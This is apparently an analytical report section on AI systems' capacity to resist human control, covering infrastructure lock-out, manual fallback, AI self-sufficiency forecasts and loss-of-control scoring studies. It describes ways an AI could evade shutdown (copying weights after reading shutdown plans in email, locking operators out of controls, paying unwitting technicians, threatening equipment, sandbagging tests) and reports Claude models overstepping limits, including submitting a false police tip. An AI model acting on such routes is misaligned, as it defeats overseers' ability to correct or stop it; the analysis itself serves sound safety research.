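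## Control of infrastructure and dependence on human labour

B's administrator access to an electricity operator gives it some control over a supply that people need. But B's chips also need electricity, repairs and a building to house them, all of which people provide. In a conflict, each side could withhold something the other needs, and the outcome would depend partly on which could go without for longer. Neither a list of the infrastructure that AI systems can operate nor the fact that AI still needs people is enough on its own to assess this balance.

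### Four degrees of control

"An AI controls the water supply" could mean that it reads the gauges or that it runs the whole system without staff. At a pumping station, the possibilities look like this:

| Degree | What the AI system can do | What people must do to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | Read the pressure gauges and message the staff | Close the connection |
| Operating | Start pumps and open valves | Revoke its account |
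| Locking others out | Stop the staff from using the controls | Work the valves by hand, or rebuild the control system |
| Maintaining | Replace worn seals and broken pumps, using robots | Seize the station, since withholding repairs no longer works |

A system can have one of the abilities to operate infrastructure, lock others out of it, or maintain it without having the others. For example, criminals use ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays, to lock owners out of machines the criminals could not run themselves. In a shutdown attempt, the ability to lock others out matters most, because a system that can only operate pumps loses control of them as soon as somebody revokes its account. The ability to maintain equipment matters only if the standoff lasts long enough for something to break.

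A deployment's context, affordances and permissions, the three features that Stix and colleagues consider, help explain how a system comes to have a given degree of control. The context is the environment and the use case. An AI model that transliterates old documents for an army and one that helps choose targets are both "in the military", but only the second is in what they call a high-stakes context, where failures would be severe and could spread before anyone had time to react. Affordances, such as internet access, determine what a system can reach, and permissions determine what it may do there. A system can have either without the other, so it might be able to reach a social media site but not be allowed to post there.

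Some affordances let a system gain others. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, which lets it allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. These abilities may help it resist a shutdown more than control of a pumping station would. Stix and colleagues recommend removing every affordance that a task doesn't need and restricting the rest through permissions. They doubt that these limits will last long, since companies gain by giving capable systems more freedom, and future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant it.

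### The October 2026 website incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) gives real examples of AI systems going beyond what their developer intended. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

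In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms.

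The model was connected to the police website only in the weakest sense, since anyone with a browser can fill in a tip form and the police could ignore what it sent. A map of the agencies involved would therefore make its reach into government look broader than it was. Running commands on someone else's server goes further, because it lets the model operate part of a machine that the owner had not opened to it. None of Anthropic's four categories involves locking an owner out. The company says the real-world impact was minimal and the incidents were much less serious than the cybersecurity ones it had reported in July and September.

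The delay is more worrying, because a model that had been trying to establish itself somewhere would have had two months to do it. The tip was dated July 18, and the Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable". However, Anthropic's decision alone was enough to take internet access away from every model it was testing. Once it understood the problem, it turned off live access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

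### Who gains from a central position

Some infrastructure matters more than its size suggests because so much else passes through it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states use control of such infrastructure as leverage. It describes the world economy as networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Newcomers join the hub that everyone already uses, which makes it even harder to avoid.

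Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with authority over a hub like this can gain by reading what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or by cutting others off, the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get SWIFT's records and search them for terrorist financing. In 2012, pressure from the United States and a European ban made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, including the central bank. Lifting that ban became a key part of the later agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

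Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition in terms of any "actor" that can exploit its position in a network. In principle an AI system could be one, though the history of SWIFT suggests caution. SWIFT ran the hub but gained very little leverage from it, and the leverage went instead to the governments that could give SWIFT orders. SWIFT refused an international request for its data in 1992 and held out for most of that decade, but it gave in to the US Treasury after 2001. It kept a full copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, where American law applied.

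An AI system that runs a payment hub on its owner's servers could process every payment in the country and still have no leverage if the owner can replace it within hours. To gain leverage, it would have to lock people out or do something they could not do without it.

The panopticon effect requires much less control of infrastructure. An agent connected to a company's email can learn through that connection alone that managers plan to shut it down on Thursday, and it could copy its weights elsewhere before then. A list of the power stations and pipelines that AI systems can operate would not include this access to email.

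Chokepoints also have limits. Farrell and Newman point out that oil buyers can choose among many suppliers, so no single hub controls that market. And states that fear a chokepoint look for ways around it. After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, China began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Building an alternative can take years and create a new dependence. Banks set up SWIFT partly because they worried about relying on a messaging system owned by one New York bank, and within a few decades nearly all relied on SWIFT.

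### When manual fallback removes the leverage

People can sometimes find a substitute within hours by doing the work themselves. An AI system that withholds a service has leverage only until they either restore the service without it or get it out of the controls:

Duration of leverage = the shorter of (time to restore the service without the AI, time to remove the AI from the controls)

Suppose an AI system locks a water company out of its pumping stations. Engineers need five days to rebuild the control system, but crews can open the valves by hand within six hours. The AI's leverage lasts six hours, even though it stays in the control system for five days. If the company no longer has crews who know how to operate the valves, the leverage lasts all five days.

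Something similar happened in December 2015, when human hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged some of the companies' remote-control equipment. The hackers had reached the third degree of control, but staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours.

Ukraine's electricity distributors had manual switches and staff who knew how to operate them. A company that has removed the switches or the staff would take longer to restore power. Restoration also takes longer when more sites are affected. If ten crews can each restore one substation every two hours, they need two hours for ten substations and 40 hours for 200. Some services cannot be run manually at all. For example, clerks with telephones could not process a day's card payments for a large country.

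Manual fallback also doesn't help once an AI system has destroyed the equipment. A crew can reopen a valve that the system has closed, but if the system has run a pump until it burned out, the crew has to repair or replace it. An AI system could therefore keep some leverage by threatening to break equipment that takes months to replace. Simple mechanical protection, such as a switch that cuts the motor when it overheats and that no software can override, weakens this threat. An assessment of infrastructure control should cover those switches as well as passwords.

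### Self-sufficient AI

AI systems' capacity to resist human control also depends on what they need from people. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone at which they would need nothing, the self-sufficient AI population. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

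Merely staying on would take constant work. Robots would have to maintain the power plants, the lines and the buildings that hold the chips, and replace parts as they wore out. To make more copies, the systems could at first rewrite their own code to fit more instances on the same hardware, but those savings would run out. They would then need more hardware, and the robots would have to:

1. mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors
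2. turn it into silicon wafers
3. etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines
4. put up buildings for the chips
5. build new power sources to run them

Over a longer period, AI systems would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if everyone died while people were still doing that job, there might be no robots in place to take over. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to automate the whole chain within a couple of years of being able to. She also expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody is sure whether the AI systems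 could manage without them.

She chose the milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would shut down soon afterwards. But she adds that AI systems might take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Later in 2026, the magazine Asterisk published a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, give very different forecasts:

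| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | Not stated | Under 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | Not stated | 10% to 20% |

Lee bases his forecast largely on his experience covering robots. He once visited a university where small robots were delivering lunches around campus, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the robot company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, even though the hardware had needed no breakthrough. He drew the same lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, software from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, handled 99% of situations, but it proved very hard to predict when it would handle 99.99%.

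**Hands.** Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which are improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also a problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody yet has sensors good enough to record what a hand feels, so there is little data to train robots on. One reply is that robots could use other kinds of sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

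A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs within days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee considers this gap as important as the difference in their hands. For most tasks today, a simple machine bolted to the floor does 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid could, and a person carries the parts to it.

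**Scale.** Cotra asks whether, once robots have good enough bodies and production is doubling every year, one should simply extrapolate. Lee agrees that costs then fall predictably, but he thinks that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. The arithmetic roughly supports him. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, they need this long:

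| Robots working at once | If robots never wear out | If each lasts one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 years | 14 years |
| 100 million | 14 years | 20 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years | 24 years |

On scale alone, the two disagree less than their forecasts suggest. Doubling produces enough robots within Cotra's ten years if millions are enough and today's bodies will do, but not if the world needs 100 million and no adequate prototype exists yet. The table also shows why Lee worries about repair, since robots that last only a week delay the first million by seven years. The later rows deserve little weight because no industry can double its output forever.

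**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart them, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that chip-making is so profitable that companies will train AI systems on exactly those tasks, and that AI systems may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by reading, experimenting and failing for a while. Collier objects that a chip factory depends on thousands of humbler suppliers who have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work too, much as language models learned coding, essay-writing and conversation at about the same time.

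Cotra's optimism about learning has some support, because AI has repeatedly beaten her own forecasts for software. But nobody has to build a factory to improve software, and Lee's examples are of products that worked and still spread slowly. Ten years looks early for the whole chain, from quartz mine to finished chip. Lee's median of 50 years, though, makes very little allowance for AI systems that help to design the robots. Cotra also thinks much more intelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably work something out, but thinks it could take decades.

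### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra expects weaker milestones, such as how many people AI systems still need, to be more directly relevant to policymakers than full self-sufficiency. She guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI population running, and Lee doesn't dispute this. They disagree about how far that number could fall before robots can do everything. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. These people might have no special training, and would wear cameras and earpieces so that AI systems could tell them what to do.

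Lee agrees that AI could direct a society of willing people in this way a decade or more before robots replaced them. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is scattered around the world and a thousand people in one place could not do it. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there for the other 1%. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

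Lee's argument seems stronger for an economy that makes as many kinds of products as today's. A population of AI systems might manage with far fewer, since chips don't need food, clothes or cars, but nobody has listed the products it would need. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people in it and track the number over time. She thinks the danger changes once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, because AI systems could then get enough help from people they coerced and people who willingly changed sides.

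### Whether dependence makes AI controllable

The case for being reassured by AI's dependence on people is that an AI system could not keep running without them. The research group AI Impacts, replying to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone might fall dead in the same second, says that "Murdering all humans is suicide" for the AI system that does it. The grid would fail, and nobody would make new chips. A system could plan to do these jobs itself, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and people would notice it practising semiconductor manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it lying.

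This is a good argument about extinction, but it assumes that the system has long-term goals and correctly judges how much it depends on people. AI Impacts acknowledges the first assumption, and notes that some humans kill others and then themselves. The practice might also attract no suspicion, because if Cotra is right, it will look like ordinary business when companies pay AI systems to run chip factories for profit.

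It's a much weaker argument about resisting control, because most of what people supply takes a long time to run out. AI Impacts puts the working life of a chip at five to seven years. The other figures here are rough:

| If people stopped supplying | A data centre would fail after |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Seconds, or a few days with generators |
| Cooling | Minutes |
| Technicians and spare parts | Months, as faults build up |
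| New chips | 5 to 7 years |

An AI system trying to avoid correction for three weeks would need electricity and cooling but not quartz mining. Nearly all of the tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate do work that the system could go without for longer than that. Their number matters a lot for whether AI could outlive humanity, but has almost no bearing on whether a system could avoid correction for three weeks.

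Cutting the electricity stops an AI immediately, but someone has to know which building to cut off, have access to it and be willing to act. One person at a switchboard may be enough if the AI is running in a company's own data centre. If copies of the AI are running on rented servers that nobody has identified, the power company could stop them only by cutting off all its other customers too.

AI systems could also keep the human help they need, most simply by paying for it. A technician who replaces a failed drive rarely knows whose program is running on the machine, and will replace the next one as long as somebody pays the bill. An agent with access to a company's budget could order the repair. Persuasion is another way, as shown by the users who defended GPT-4o without being asked. A system that controlled a town's water could try threats, though these would reveal that it was resisting.

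AI Impacts argues that a system that depends on human labour would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which is much harder than persuading a chosen few. That is true if the workers know what they are being asked to support. But miners and technicians already do this work for wages, so anyone who wanted them to stop would have to organise a refusal. A refusal across the whole chip industry would hurt every hospital and bank that needs computers, so governments would be slow to call for one.

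The number of people an AI system needs is easy to confuse with the number it takes to stop it. One system might rely on ten million people and be unaffected if any one of them left, while another might rely on a single electrician who could quickly turn it off. The second system is far easier to control, although it depends on fewer people.

### The balance on the ladder, and in Deployments A and B

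Infrastructure control matters mainly for the two lower rungs of the ladder. A system connected to infrastructure can get early warning of a shutdown. If it operates something important, people may hesitate to shut it down, and if it locks them out, it can delay them until they restore the service by hand. Dependence on electricity and hosting affects whether a system can survive a shutdown attempt and last against a sustained response, which are the second and third rungs. Self-sufficiency matters only near the top. A system needs it to prevail once people are gone or have all refused to help, but can prevail without it if its opponents give up while other people keep working for it.

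Deployment A can act on infrastructure only with a person's approval. Its million instances could still stop working without permission, and customers would lose the service. A strike would not protect the instances from being switched off, because the company already intended to stop them. It might have more effect against a correction meant to leave A running, because the company would want the work to continue.

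B already operates part of a regional electricity network. Its administrator access may also let it change other people's passwords, which would take it to the third degree. If the operator can revoke B's account from outside the system, B keeps control for the ten minutes this takes. If B changes the passwords first, it keeps control until crews reach the substations. If the operator has no crews who can work the switches, B might keep control for days. But if B's chips are in the same region, a blackout would also cut their grid power and leave them running on generators.

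Neither deployment can maintain anything physical, so neither is remotely self-sufficient. They still differ in how much upkeep they need. Suppose that each chip uses a kilowatt, including its cooling, and that 5% of chips fail each year:

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 megawatts | 200 kilowatts |
| Chips that fail | About 14 a day | 10 a year |
| Chips left after a year without repairs | 95,000 | 190 |

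A needs as much electricity as a small power station produces. B could run on a large diesel generator, and a few technicians could keep B in repair without knowing what it was. Both would still have 95% of their chips working after a year without repairs, so withholding repairs would stop either one only slowly. People can withhold electricity and hosting quickly. One company can do this to A, but several owners would have to do it to B, after working out which 200 chips to unplug.

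## Whether the measures can be combined in one score

Deployment A leads on copies, compute and revenue, and Deployment B leads on freedom to act and on infrastructure, so their overall ranking depends on how much weight each measure gets. CINC, the index of national capability, avoids this problem by giving its six components equal weight. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) used the results of past disputes to work out how much each component should count.

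### Fitting a score to past disputes

To compare two states, researchers usually turn their CINC scores into a ratio:

Capability ratio = CINC of A ÷ (CINC of A + CINC of B)

The farming empire and the industrial state in the earlier example both scored 0.13. Their ratio is 0.5, which suggests an even fight. But one of them produces 25 times as much steel as the other, a difference that is lost in the average.

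In *The Balance of Power and War*, Carroll and Kenkel used each component as a separate predictor in an "ensemble", which combines the forecasts of several statistical models. The models are trained on disputes with known results and can detect patterns that fixed weights can't represent, for example if a large population helped only states that also had industry. The ensemble estimates the probability that one state would beat another if they fought. Many old statistics are missing, and Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data* describes how they filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which creates several plausible versions of each missing figure so that the forecasts reflect the uncertainty.

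The capability ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how disputes end. The new score, built from the same data, was about ten times better. This must refer to how much each measure improves on guessing, not to the number of correct forecasts, since even random guesses are sometimes right. For example, if the ratio removed 2% of the error in a random guess, the new score would remove about 20% and leave 80%.

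The finding about the ratio seems to contradict Beckley's test, in which CINC correctly predicted the winner of 64% of disputes. The results differ mainly because Beckley left out disputes without a clear winner. Suppose 800 of 1,000 disputes end in stalemate. Someone who forecast a stalemate every time would be right 800 times. CINC might predict the winner in 128 of the other 200, which is 64%, and still barely help distinguish those 200 from the 800. A weaker side that forces a stalemate has partly succeeded in resisting, so the test that includes stalemates is more relevant here.

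Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the old score with their own in 18 published studies. Their score usually fitted the data better, including data held back from the fitting. When they repeated another study, from 2008, the conclusion changed. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had far more power than the other. So the choice of measure can matter, even if the measures usually agree.

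### A score for AI models

Nobody has hundreds of contests between people and AI systems to learn from. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, therefore chose a formula first and tested it on simulations afterwards. It has three factors, which resemble the means, motive and opportunity in METR's report, and 13 aspects:

| Factor | Aspects |
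|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy |
| Harmful capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| Evasion of monitoring | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, and sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose to hide an ability.

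The models took 29 tests, each scored from 0 to 1. The autonomy score, for instance, is the average of two results: the share of 500 real software problems that the model fixed, and its marks on 35 tasks covering the steps of copying itself to another machine. Huang and colleagues average the tests within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiply the factors:

Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

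To test whether the score predicts anything, they wrote 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios, for 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent on a shared computer is short of memory and might kill another agent's program to free some. A case counts as a failure if the agent takes the harmful action and a monitoring model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, doesn't catch it.

Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models (the square of the correlation). Forecasting which scenarios a model would fail was harder. For that, Huang and colleagues gave each model a separate score for each scenario, using only the three aspects that the scenario combined. Over all 260 pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so these scores accounted for only about 32% of the variation.

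Capability alone did not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on evasion and failed more often. Alibaba's Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher on motive when they reasoned at length before answering than when they answered directly. All 13 models are older than today's best, so the ranking is out of date, but the method can be repeated on newer models.

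Every model scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues consider these scores below a substantial level, but the product of three numbers smaller than 1 is bound to look small. For example, a model with 0.55 on every factor would score 0.17. Nobody has observed a real loss of control at any score, so no one can say where on the scale the danger begins.

### Adding and multiplying

CINC adds its components and Huang and colleagues multiply theirs. The choice can reverse a ranking, as two invented models show:

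| | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Model Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

Averaging the components makes sense when one can make up for another, as when a state with few soldiers spends more on weapons, but they should be multiplied when every one is necessary. Model X has a strong motive to do harm and the skills for it, but the monitor nearly always catches it, and neither motive nor skill helps it much to avoid being caught. Huang and colleagues' formula is better on this point.

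Multiplication has its own weakness because the result depends on what counts as zero, which depends on how hard the tests are. If the testers switch to an easier evasion test and both models gain 0.2, X scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.24 and Y scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.18. X is ahead again, although neither model has changed. Errors also compound. If all three factors are 20% too high, the product is 73% too high. Beckley's proxy has the same problem with errors in GDP, but to a lesser degree.

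Huang and colleagues average the scores within each factor, where the case for averaging is weaker. A model that scored 1 on one form of evasion and 0 on the other four would get 0.2 for the factor, the same as a model that scored 0.2 on all five. But the first model has one method that always works, which may be all it needs. Taking the highest of the five scores would capture this, though it would also exaggerate the effect of a single lucky result.

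The same choices arise in combining the five measures of AI power. Here are Deployments A and B scored in the manner of CINC, by their shares of the total:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Compute | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Revenue | 100% | 0% |
| Freedom to act without approval | 0% | 100% |
| Infrastructure usable without approval | 0% | 100% |
| Average of all five | 59.9% | 40.1% |
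| Average without compute | 49.95% | 50.05% |

Adding the measures puts A well ahead of B, but copies and compute count the same hardware twice, and without compute the two score the same. Multiplying the measures gives both deployments a score of zero, because each has a zero on at least one measure. A's zeros are relevant, since agents that can do nothing without approval are badly placed to resist. B's zero is for revenue, which B doesn't need. A product makes sense only if every measure in it is of something a system needs in order to resist.

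### What the 0.84 is worth

Thirteen models are very few. Statisticians usually put an interval around a correlation r by converting it to another scale, with n as the number of models:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

With 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.95 (Fisher's z = 1.22, standard error 0.32). This interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the 13 models are independent, and five of them are Qwen models from one company.

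Equal weights are arbitrary, but Huang and colleagues' decision to use them looks wise given the small sample. They could have fitted the weights to the failure rates, as Carroll and Kenkel did with disputes. But with 13 aspects and only 13 models, some set of weights would almost certainly have matched the failure rates perfectly without helping to predict the rate for a fourteenth model.

A bigger worry is that each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list that the score covers. Two of the evasion tests already measure how often a model gets through a risky task without the monitor catching it, which is nearly the definition of failure in the scenarios. It's useful to know that the score predicts results in the scenarios, because its tests are easier to run, but this doesn't show how models would behave in real use.

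Some scenarios also put strong pressure on the models. In one published example, the agent's instructions included an explicit order to keep a piece of malicious software that it was supposed to delete. A model that fails there may have a misaligned motive, or it may just be following instructions.

Even a perfect forecast of these failures would cover only part of resistance. A failure means that a monitor missed something. Nobody in the simulations then discovers the problem and spends a week trying to shut the agent down, so the failure rate is evidence about how a model might start to resist but provides little evidence about the upper rungs of the ladder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed and that their formula leaves out how the three factors affect one another over a long task.

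### Motive in a measure of capacity

Capacity to resist control takes a system's inclination as given, but a third of this score is inclination. Two more invented models show what difference that makes:

| | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Full score | Without motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Model Q | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The full score rates them as equally risky, which may be fair as a rough estimate of overall risk. But P would be far harder to stop if it ever tried to resist human control, so someone designing off-switches needs the figures in the last column.

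Leaving motive out of the score doesn't isolate capacity, because the evasion tests partly measure what a model is willing to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act on it, and Huang and colleagues suggest that alignment training may explain much of the difference. The models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, 0.21 on sabotage and 0.18 on sandbagging. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to inability and how much to reluctance.

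The capability factor gives too little weight to the self-copying tasks, which would matter most. They make up half of the autonomy score and therefore only a sixth of the factor. A third of the factor is knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which would hardly help a system stay running.

The motive factor includes even odder measures. One of its two curiosity tests gives a model a higher score the more often it asks clarifying questions about ambiguous requests, which many people would want an agent to do. Sycophancy was among the highest-scoring aspects, but a model that is too eager to please might be especially likely to comply when someone tells it to stop.

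### What a test of power-seeking measures

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) set out to measure inclination by itself in *SysAdmin*. They put a model in charge of a simulated Linux computer, gave it ordinary administrative jobs that it could finish with limited permissions, and compared what it took with what it needed. For example, if a model asked to create an account that can only read log files did so but also gave itself full administrator rights, that would count as power-seeking, because the job didn't require those rights.

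Azarm and colleagues tested seven models on 2,800 tasks under four conditions. In some conditions, they warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, to see whether a threat would bring out self-preservation. Other AI models judged the transcripts. These judges tended to flag too much, so the researchers corrected the results using a sample that people had labelled. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0% to about 5% across the models. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates don't seem to result from the judges failing to recognise it.

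By design, SysAdmin's score doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded at its job. A clumsy model that tried to get extra permissions it couldn't use would score the same as a skilled one that could take over the machine. SysAdmin therefore doesn't measure capacity, and a low score can't show that a model would be easy to stop. It is better evidence of how often a model would seek power, at least in routine work. Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 cases of power-seeking a day in a deployment that did 100,000 tasks daily.

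Azarm and colleagues found other misbehaviour more pronounced than power-seeking, including attempts to game the tests and resistance to having goals changed. Resistance to goal changes comes close to resisting correction, but they don't classify it as power-seeking, so the headline figure excludes the result most relevant to human control.

A combined score also depends heavily on the choice of test. Huang and colleagues gave one Qwen model 0.39 for motive. If the formula used 0.05 instead, the top of SysAdmin's range, the model's loss-of-control score would fall by a factor of almost eight. The two numbers measure different things, and neither is obviously the right one to multiply by.

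### The quality of the component tests

Any formula also has the faults of the measures it combines. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies for such faults, asking whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the reviewers answered these questions independently and settled differences by majority vote.

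They combined the answers using a weakest-link rule rather than a sum or a product. A single rating of "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative", however well it did on the other questions. This is strict, but it suits evidence better than averaging would, because a study that measured the wrong thing thoroughly shouldn't get partial credit.

No study did well on the third question. None was strong enough overall to support a firm judgement that a property was present, and only one could support a firm judgement that a property was absent. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of self-copying conflicted. Better tests may not be possible for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet, for example, would require letting it try.

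The review and the score differ most visibly on situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible", mainly because the study with the strongest methods found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it, but they couldn't show whether a model knew something about itself or had only memorised it. Stricter scoring of the same studies would have changed the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring to "weakly plausible". Huang and colleagues gave the property an average of 0.71 and called it well established. They tested newer models on different tasks, including one in which the model had to find a monitoring program among other files, so both could be right. But a reader who saw only the final product would not know that one of the numbers in it is disputed.

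Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they judged each property separately and did not model how the properties combine. Huang and colleagues' score does address that limitation. A weak combined test may still be better than several weak separate ones, provided that people treat the result as a reason to investigate further.

### No common unit

Kitchen makes a more basic objection to aggregate scores, which is that different kinds of power have no common unit. This matters because a state usually can't easily convert one kind into another, such as diplomatic capacity into submarines. States also don't all want power for the same purpose, so they lack a shared goal against which the kinds might be compared. Kitchen thinks adding up works best within a single field such as finance, where the components are similar and have a price.

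Only some measures of AI power can be added together. Chips of different makes can go into one total because each performs some number of calculations a second. But no number of chips is equivalent to an administrator's password, because an agent that needs the password to open a valve can't open it with a thousand more chips instead.

Carroll and Kenkel's method offers a partial answer. It estimates how much soldiers and steel each change the probability of winning, so it doesn't need to convert one into the other. Probability can serve as the common unit if the outcome is specific enough and there are enough cases to learn from, but both conditions are hard to meet. For AI systems, the outcome would have to be something like "still running an hour after the owner tried to stop it", and the cases would have to come from drills. Kitchen also favours simulations, including war games and red-teaming,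 because they show how each side reacts. Repeating them can show which side stays committed, since a stronger but less interested party may win the first round and then get distracted, much as Mack's great powers did.

The practical objection to Kitchen is that regulators must decide which models need extra checks, and companies must decide whether to release a model. Both decisions need a threshold, which seems to require a single number. Kitchen accepts that governments can't do without some assessment of power. But a decision can use several thresholds instead of one. A company could refuse to deploy any system that it couldn't stop within an hour, and separately refuse to give any agent the right to change other people's passwords, without having to weigh the two measures against each other.

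Separate thresholds can also miss risky models. Suppose the limit is 0.6 on each of Huang and colleagues' three factors. A model scoring 0.59 on every factor would pass with a product of 0.21, while Model X would fail on motive and capability with a product of 0.08. If the factors do multiply, the model that passed is the riskier one. A combined score is useful for catching cases like this and for choosing which of 13 models to examine first. It would need to be much more reliable to show that a model is safe.

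Kitchen's last worry is that improving the score could become the goal of policy. Officials with a dashboard of national power may favour whatever raises the score, just as someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about steps instead.

When the factors are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total, so a company under pressure to lower its score would work on whichever factor was easiest to change, probably motive. Customers pay for capability, whereas a developer can change a model's answers to questions about power and survival with a little extra training. If Model X had started with an evasion score of 0.9, its total would have been 0.73. Training that cut its motive score from 0.9 to 0.1 would lower the total to 0.08 without changing its capacity to resist. A model that hid its abilities during testing would also lower its score without losing any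 of that capacity.

Huang and colleagues tried such training on a Qwen model that failed 32% of the 400 cases. They trained it on the three motives where it scored above 0.3, and the failure rate fell to 25%. Training on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but weakened the model's general ability more. Its average on five ordinary benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 83.5, compared with 85.7 after training on three motives. When the researchers also warned the monitor about the model's particular strengths, the failure rate fell to 22%. The improvement therefore went beyond the test scores, at least in scenarios drawn from the same list of aspects. The researchers could identify the three motives and the strengths to warn about because they had kept the 13 scores separate.
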